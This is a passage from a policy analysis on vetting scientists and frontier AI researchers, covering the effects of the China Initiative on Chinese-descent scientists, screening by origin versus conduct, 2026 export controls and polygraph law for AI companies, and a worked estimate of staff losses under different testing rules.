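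The survey had no comparison group, but an earlier one did. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 survey by Lee and Li in which 50.7% of ethnically Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 11.7% of other scientists. The exact extent of this fear is uncertain, but the difference between the groups is large.

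### Departures and lost output

Xie and colleagues also used the affiliations on more than 2.3 million scientific papers to identify scientists who had moved. About 900 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, according to the Institute for China-America Studies' *Coming Home*. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions reports that departures rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. If that increase covers 2018 to 2021, departures grew by about 7% a year before the initiative and about 20% a year during it.

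The timing suggests the initiative contributed, but the pandemic also disrupted careers in those years, and China was becoming a better place to do research. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* lists patriotism and improved working conditions among the reasons Chinese media give for scientists' return.

Flynn and colleagues dealt with some of these problems by comparing ethnically Chinese researchers with others before and after 2016, when relations between the United States and China began to deteriorate. They found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, while those who enrolled became only 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Sandia's survey had suggested a similar pattern, as far more people said they would not have applied than said they would resign.

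Among ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States, productivity fell by 8–11% and the rate of exit rose by 10%, according to the latest summary of the paper by Flynn and colleagues. In the October 2024 version, the fall was 2–6% and the rise was 7%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. That version defined exit as no longer publishing at all. The 10% rise is relative, so if 5% of researchers would otherwise have exited in a given year, it would bring the figure to 5.5%.

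Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for China and three had gone elsewhere. That is a loss of about 2.3% a year. The figure does not include researchers who decided not to come to the United States.

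*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) reports that about half of 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent had entered American academia after 2018, and treats this as evidence that political tensions harmed older professors. But the study counted only professors still in their jobs. Their cumulative number grew by about 10% a year since 2000, and at that rate about half would have been hired in the last seven years even if nobody had left.

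More recent departures are even harder to attribute to suspicion. *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (Times Higher Education, 2026) counts more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists who had left American posts for China so far that year. But *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that top performers had been growing more likely to return than their colleagues since 2003. Other scientists were thinking of leaving too. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) cites a study in which the share of early-career biomedical researchers expecting to leave the country rose from 7% in October 2024 to 28% in March 2025.

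### How much this reveals about vetting

A prosecution can send a scientist to prison, whereas a failed clearance review usually means losing access to secret work. Clearance applicants also agree in advance to let investigators examine their lives. Most of the academics in these studies had made no such agreement and were doing open research. Many of the students were foreign nationals, who would generally have to become citizens before they could hold a Q clearance. If they stay away, the loss to a weapons laboratory may therefore not be noticeable for a decade.

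*Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), the preprint of the survey, reports one result that relates more closely to vetting: scientists who had received inquiries about their disclosures were no more likely to want to leave than those who had not. This suggests that the general atmosphere did more harm than the inquiries. Flynn and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, because the decline began before the China Initiative and extended to ethnically Chinese students who were not from China.

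The same clearance interview might therefore deter many more Chinese American scientists after a case like Lee's than in a year without one. None of these studies tested that directly. Because the security questionnaire asks about relatives' citizenship, researchers could compare how often applicants with and without relatives in China withdrew from the clearance process before and after March 1999.

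### Screening by origin or by conduct

Defenders of closer scrutiny argue that national and family ties are relevant to vetting because foreign intelligence services exploit them. Someone with parents in China, for example, may be vulnerable to pressure through them. American officials have accused Beijing of using Chinese students to collect intellectual property. China's Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, often allowed or encouraged recruits to keep their American posts while working in China, and one of its branches has mainly attracted Chinese-born researchers (Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023)).

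A group can be more likely than others to include spies even though very few of its members are spies. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 employees, 500 of whom have close relatives in a rival country, and the chance of being a spy is one in 1,000 for those 500 and one in 5,000 for everyone else. An investigator who started with the 500 would find spies at five times the rate, but 999 in every 1,000 people with such relatives would be loyal. On average, about four-fifths of the spies would be among the other 9,500 employees.

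In 2003, the authorities arrested former FBI agent James Smith and his informant, Katrina Leung, for allegedly mishandling defence information related to China (Congressional Research Service's *China*). Checks aimed at people of Chinese descent would not have covered Smith.

The alternative is to screen for conduct, such as hiding a foreign job, failing to report a contact or copying files without permission. In *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, Donovan (2026), a former White House official for research security, accepts that some researchers have concealed ties to foreign militaries, but notes that prosecutors have struggled to connect concealment with espionage. He wants the government to base its controls on the risk of the work and to classify what needs protecting.

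Donovan also warns that excluding people can help a rival. In the 1950s the United States detained and deported Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, over suspected communist sympathies, and Qian later built China's missile and space programmes. No one can know what he would have done if he had been allowed to stay and work.

Screening for foreign contacts can affect some ethnic groups much more than others. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied the NIH investigations by comparing two groups of life scientists: 35,140 who had worked with colleagues in China and 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere. Its figures imply that about 53% of the Asian scientists in the sample had collaborators in China, compared with 27% of the others. Even a rule that treated every such collaboration alike would therefore affect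 Asian scientists in the sample about twice as often as the others.

After 2018, the scientists with Chinese collaborators published about 2% less than the comparison group, and citations of their work fell by about 10%. The overall fall in citations was almost the same for Asian and non-Asian scientists, which suggests that contacts mattered more than ancestry. However, citations of work funded by the NIH or by China fell more for Asian scientists. Among the scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed, those of Chinese heritage were also more reluctant to collaborate with China.

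The Energy Department's 2006 rule is closer to screening by conduct, since one trigger for a polygraph is evidence of secret or hostile dealings with foreigners. To check whether evaluators apply the rule evenly, the department would have to compare people with similar foreign contacts but different origins. It could not have done so in 2001, because security officials had told Friedman that systematically recording employees' national origin might itself look like profiling.

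## Would frontier AI researchers respond in the same way?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now worry about spies much as the weapons laboratories did in 1999. Their most closely guarded secret is a model's weights, the numbers that encode it, because anyone who copies them can run the model. AI researchers could probably leave over vetting more easily than weapons scientists, since so many other employers want them. But federal law keeps most private companies from using polygraphs, and the harshest security rule imposed on AI staff so far concerned nationality.

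### What Washington did in 2026

In early June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the country's most advanced AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave them 120 days to do so and listed six kinds of help the government might offer, including "assisting with personnel vetting". Companies can turn the help down. The memorandum does not specify which employees officials would vet or how, and it does not mention polygraphs. The Washington think tank IFP (2025) had already proposed that the government help the builders and operators of AI data centres screen their staff.

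A week later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two of its Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. Its own foreign employees also lost access.

The order seems to have been about a risk from the model rather than the loyalty of those employees. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports Anthropic's understanding that officials were worried about a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards, which would let people use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Foreign staff lost access because, under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts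 as exporting it to that person's home country. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented because it applied export law to the mere use of a model.

It is unclear how many employees the order covered. Export law broadly defines a foreign person as someone who is not a citizen, permanent resident, or protected refugee or asylee. Anthropic, however, said the order applied to "any foreign national", which could include permanent residents. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time that the government had not published the letter.

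Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, including the controls on deemed exports (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The withdrawal applied only to those two models, and Just Security warns that the government could impose similar controls on a future model from any company. It also cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. They left the idea out of a June executive order after the industry objected.

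### Proposals for graded vetting

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels for AI developers, based on how strong an attacker they could keep out. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), should withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. Nevo, who co-wrote the report, has since called for a national effort to reach that level (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*), with personnel security as one of the main tasks alongside hardware and software. The SL5 Task Force has also proposed a standard under which vetting, monitoring and access controls become stricter as a person's access grows.

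The proposal in Just Security is more specific and has three tiers:

| Access | Vetting |
| --- | --- |
| Most employees | A check of legal status and of government lists |
| People who query unreleased models, or test models for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing contact with their nationals, or business ties |
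| The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous checks, and criteria borrowed from security clearances, such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability |

None of the tiers includes a polygraph. The plan follows the logic of John Hamre's islands of secret work in an ocean of open science, but its middle tier could be very large. Researchers who build a company's next model have to query it before its release, so a rule covering everyone who queries unreleased models might apply to most of the research staff. A review of contacts with foreign nationals would also most affect people with relatives abroad.

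### What companies already do

AI companies have begun to vet and monitor their staff without waiting for the government. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a Financial Times investigation. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Anthropic says it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, and has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

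These security teams are small but growing quickly. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work that year, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, while OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine. These figures come from Ma (2026), *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, which also reports that most such jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

Some of the threats call for checks that honest applicants would hardly notice. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so. Checking applicants' identities is much less intrusive than asking about their loyalties. But Anthropic also warned that foreign governments and competitors could pressure employees after they joined, which an identity check would not prevent.

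### Polygraphs and background reports in private companies

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest that an employee or applicant take a lie detector test, or to punish anyone for refusing. The Energy Department first called its 1999 tests voluntary, but an AI company could not legally ask for volunteers. California separately forbids private employers to make a polygraph a condition of employment.

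The Act's national security exemptions allow the federal government, but not employers, to conduct tests. For counterintelligence purposes, the government may test employees of contractors to the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and certain other intelligence agencies, and employees of Energy Department contractors engaged in nuclear defence work. It may also test outside experts and consultants whose duties give them access to Top Secret information or Special Access Programs. The laboratories' scientists were contractor employees, so the Act would have protected most of them without the Energy Department exemption.

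The government might therefore be legally allowed to polygraph some staff at an AI company with a Pentagon contract. The company still could not screen them by polygraph itself, and a partnership under NSPM-11 would not necessarily make a company a contractor.

A private employer can ask an employee to take a polygraph while investigating a particular loss, such as a theft or an act of industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to whatever was lost, and the employer must reasonably suspect the employee and explain why in writing. If someone copied a model's weights, the company could ask a suspect to take a polygraph about the incident, but it could not screen its whole research staff every five years.

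Background investigations are legal, but California, where most frontier developers are headquartered, regulates them. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone must first disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing and get written permission. The person investigated can request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told senators that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

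Just Security suggests two ways around the problem. The government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access, or Congress could override the state's procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs. In either case, a researcher might lose access because of evidence they could not see or answer. Munroe made a similar complaint about polygraph charts at Los Alamos, and an AI researcher who felt that way would have more alternative employers.

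Unless Congress changes the law or the government takes over the testing, AI researchers are much more likely to face questionnaires, foreign-contact reviews and delays than polygraphs. The evidence on clearances and eligibility rules is therefore a better guide to how they would respond than the protests at Livermore are.

### How many researchers come from abroad

About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023, according to a CSET figure cited by Just Security. The share that export controls would affect must be smaller, because the 70% includes naturalised citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied overseas. The companies do not publish figures for their staff.

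The number educated in China is less certain. Just Security also cites MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent, as saying that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Just Security adds that 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions. Together, those figures would mean that 27% of all the researchers were educated in China and worked in the United States.

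That is hard to reconcile with a study by the think tank Carnegie China, which found that only 34.2% of top AI researchers worked in the United States in 2025, down from 46.4% in 2022. If both sources were right and counted similar people, about 80% of the top researchers in the United States would have studied in China. So the 72% figure is probably too high or refers to a different group.

The Carnegie study also found that the share working in China rose from 27.1% to 40.6% over the same three years (The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*). It attributes the change to Chinese researchers increasingly choosing to stay and work in China. American employers may be losing recruits who never apply, as the weapons laboratories feared they would. But growing opportunities in China could explain the change even if vetting played no part.

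### How AI researchers differ from weapons scientists

Douglas Post's programmers at Livermore could earn more in Silicon Valley, but leading AI researchers receive far larger offers. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of his company's team, but in June 2026 he left its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, for OpenAI (Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026)). Two days later John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work at DeepMind, announced a move to Anthropic. Current and former DeepMind staff told Fortune (2026) that people were leaving because of rivals' cash offers, stock in companies that had yet to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. People who change employers this readily could also leave over an intrusive questionnaire.

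Money can also keep people in their jobs. Stock that employees forfeit by leaving early gives them a reason to stay, much as Tom Reitter expected pensions to keep older staff at Livermore. That reason weakens when employees own shares they can sell. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 may eventually make many of its researchers rich enough to refuse vetting on principle, an option Richard Sharp lacked because he could not afford to quit.

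An outside offer matters more if the other employer doesn't have the same rule. If only one AI company introduced strict vetting, its researchers could avoid it by joining a competitor. This gives every company a reason not to introduce strict vetting alone, and RAND lists competitive pressure among the obstacles to stronger security at AI developers. If the government imposed the same vetting on all of them, a researcher who objected would have to give up frontier work or leave the country. Each company could therefore lose fewer people under a uniform rule than if it adopted the rule alone.

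AI researchers can do similar work at start-ups and universities, whereas a physicist who leaves nuclear weapons design can hardly practise it anywhere else. In August 2026, for example, Google's long-time chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other senior DeepMind researchers left to launch a company. AI companies may also find it easier than Los Alamos did to offer unrestricted jobs to people who refuse vetting, since much of their work is on products already on sale. But being kept away from unreleased models would be as damaging to a researcher who specialises in training the next model as losing a clearance was to a weapons designer.

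The weapons scientists had accepted a military purpose when they joined, and many of the protesters had kept secrets for decades. AI researchers joined commercial companies, and some object to military work altogether. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepMind had "a very public fight with its own staff" over defence contracts. If Pentagon or intelligence officials helped with the vetting, such employees might see it as a step towards military control and object even if the questions were mild. But researchers who consider advanced AI dangerous may regard guarding the weights as part of the job.

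Citizenship probably makes the biggest difference. Most weapons scientists who held Q clearances were citizens, so they could choose whether to take a polygraph. A foreign AI researcher cannot satisfy a rule that excludes foreign persons, however willing they are to answer questions. Licences only partly solve this problem. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Nationals of some partner countries can receive certain technology without a licence, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. The separate rules on military technology are stricter and include a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals.

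The last difference favours the AI companies. The Energy Department imposed its tests on people who had joined on other terms, and the June 2026 order also affected serving staff overnight. A company can avoid this by vetting only new recruits. That leaves existing staff unvetted, but the faster the company grows, the less protection it gives up. If its staff doubled every year and nobody left, half its workforce would be vetted after one year and three-quarters after two. At the weapons complex, where about 4% of critically skilled workers left each year, replacing half the existing staff with vetted recruits would have taken about 17 years.

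### What AI researchers have done so far

There is little direct evidence of AI researchers leaving over security policy, and CSET's 2020 survey of AI professionals did not cover vetting. The best-known case is only partly relevant. Yao Shunyu, a physicist, joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left for Google DeepMind about a year later. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40% of the decision to strong disagreement with Anthropic's "anti-china statements", particularly an announcement that called China an "adversarial nation".

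Yao was objecting to the company's public statements, not to any check on its staff, and by the same estimate, most of the decision had other causes. Yao moved to a competitor owned by another American company, so the United States did not lose the researcher, and Yao still recommended Anthropic as one of the best places for physicists to start in AI. But the case suggests, as do the studies of the China Initiative, that talk of a hostile country can put researchers off even when nobody investigates them.

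Researchers could learn more from the June order. No one appears to have published how many Anthropic employees resigned or how many candidates turned the company down because of it. An 18-day interruption may have been too short to make many people quit, but foreign candidates now know that the government can cut them off from their work without warning. Because the order named only Anthropic, researchers could compare the change in the share of foreign candidates accepting the company's offers after June 2026 with the change at its competitors. They could use American candidates' acceptance rates at the same companies to account for changes in pay and reputation. The test would probably understate the effect, since foreign candidates may have concluded that any AI company could receive a similar order.

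### Locking the companies down or keeping the talent

Those who want tighter security argue that strict vetting burdens an AI company with slower hiring and lost staff, while much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on the rest of the country. A company left to itself will therefore probably do less than the country needs. For this reason, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of these companies as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions.

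They can also point to the October 2026 arrest of an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of planting a listening device in one of the company's conference rooms. Prosecutors allege that the engineer was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official paid for the engineer's wife and infant son to fly to Saudi Arabia (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

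The allegations support some kinds of vetting more than others. Continuing checks on foreign contacts and unexplained gifts might have flagged a problem, but a ban on Chinese nationals would not have addressed a Saudi connection. The alleged target was a conversation, and limits on who can copy model weights would not protect the ideas researchers discuss in meetings. Far more people know those ideas than can access the weights.

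Opponents of strict rules fear that they will drive the best researchers to other countries. Just Security argues that the United States leads in AI partly because it attracts talent from abroad, and that treating every foreign national as a presumptive risk would forfeit this advantage. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes China's push to recruit with a new visa for scientists and lucrative research grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreigners.

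But the same article reports that China has had little success with researchers from elsewhere. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person in China had made the opposite move. An American who refused to answer a questionnaire would probably join a start-up, and few British or Indian researchers seem likely to choose Beijing over London or Toronto. Those at risk of leaving for China are mainly Chinese researchers, who already have other reasons to go. CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see greater opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley.

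China also depends less on returning researchers than it once did. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports that a Hoover Institution and Stanford study found China now produces frontier researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad. This weakens both sides' arguments. Excluding Chinese researchers from American companies would slow China less than it once might have. Each researcher who went home would also add less to China's existing capabilities, although the United States would still lose that person's work.

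The two sides are partly arguing about different losses. When a researcher moves from Anthropic to Google, Anthropic loses a great deal but the country loses very little. The country loses more when a researcher gives up frontier research, and most when one joins a Chinese competitor. Vetting that people dislike but can pass should mostly cause moves within the United States, provided some employers there have less strict rules. Bans by nationality are much more likely to push people towards China, because they apply to the researchers with the best offers there and leave them no way to comply. Sheehan and Zhuang found that most of the leading researchers who had left American institutions went to China.

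### An illustration with 1,000 researchers

A simple calculation shows how much the scope of a rule matters. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 researchers, none of whom is a spy, and the government tests them under one of the exemptions in the 1988 law. Assume that 5% of those called for testing refuse and 2% of those tested fail. The refusal rate lies between the 2% of Sandia's technical staff who said they would resign over a polygraph and the 9% who said they would transfer. The failure rate is what Energy Department officials expected.

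If the government tests all 1,000 people, 50 refuse and 19 of the other 950 fail, so the rule disrupts 69 careers. If it tests only the 50 who can copy the weights or disable safeguards, it should expect two or three refusals and about one failure, disrupting about 3.5 careers on average.

The number who leave the company probably falls even further, because the short list leaves 950 other research jobs that the company can offer to people who refuse the test. If every research post required a test, it would have none to offer. John Browne could not find thousands of unclassified jobs for refusers at Los Alamos, but this company would need to find only two or three.

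In the next table, one assumption changes at a time. The figures are averages and include people who refuse, fail, leave in protest or lose access.

| Change | Everyone tested | 50 posts tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69 | 3.5 |
| 0.2% fail | 52 | 2.6 |
| 10% fail | 145 | 7.3 |
| 1% refuse | 30 | 1.5 |
| 20% refuse | 216 | 10.8 |
| 5% of the people outside the tested posts leave in protest | 69 | 51 |
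| The rule also bars foreign persons, who make up 30% of staff | 348 | 17.4 |

If the government tests everyone, the refusal rate matters more than the error rate over these ranges. A more accurate test would not bring back people who object to being tested at all.

The estimate for the short list depends most on the assumption that only the people called for a test react to it. If 5% of the other 950 also leave, total departures rise from 3.5 to 51 and the short list loses most of its advantage. Nobody knows how likely this is. At the weapons laboratories, far more people expected a test than ever took one, and Congress soon widened the requirement. AI researchers who expected a list of 50 to grow in the same way might leave before they were added to it.

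Even a low refusal rate could also cause a serious loss. With a 5% refusal rate, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 refuses, and that person may be one of the few who understand how the company's largest training runs work. The company could reduce this risk by training deputies before announcing the rule.

If the company tested everyone, barring foreign persons would affect more people than anything else in the table. Even without a polygraph, the ban would remove 300 of the 1,000 researchers, more than four times the 69 lost to refusals and failures in the original example. It would remove more than 69 if foreign persons made up at least 7% of the staff. The 30% used here is only a guess, but companies could replace it with the actual share from their personnel records.
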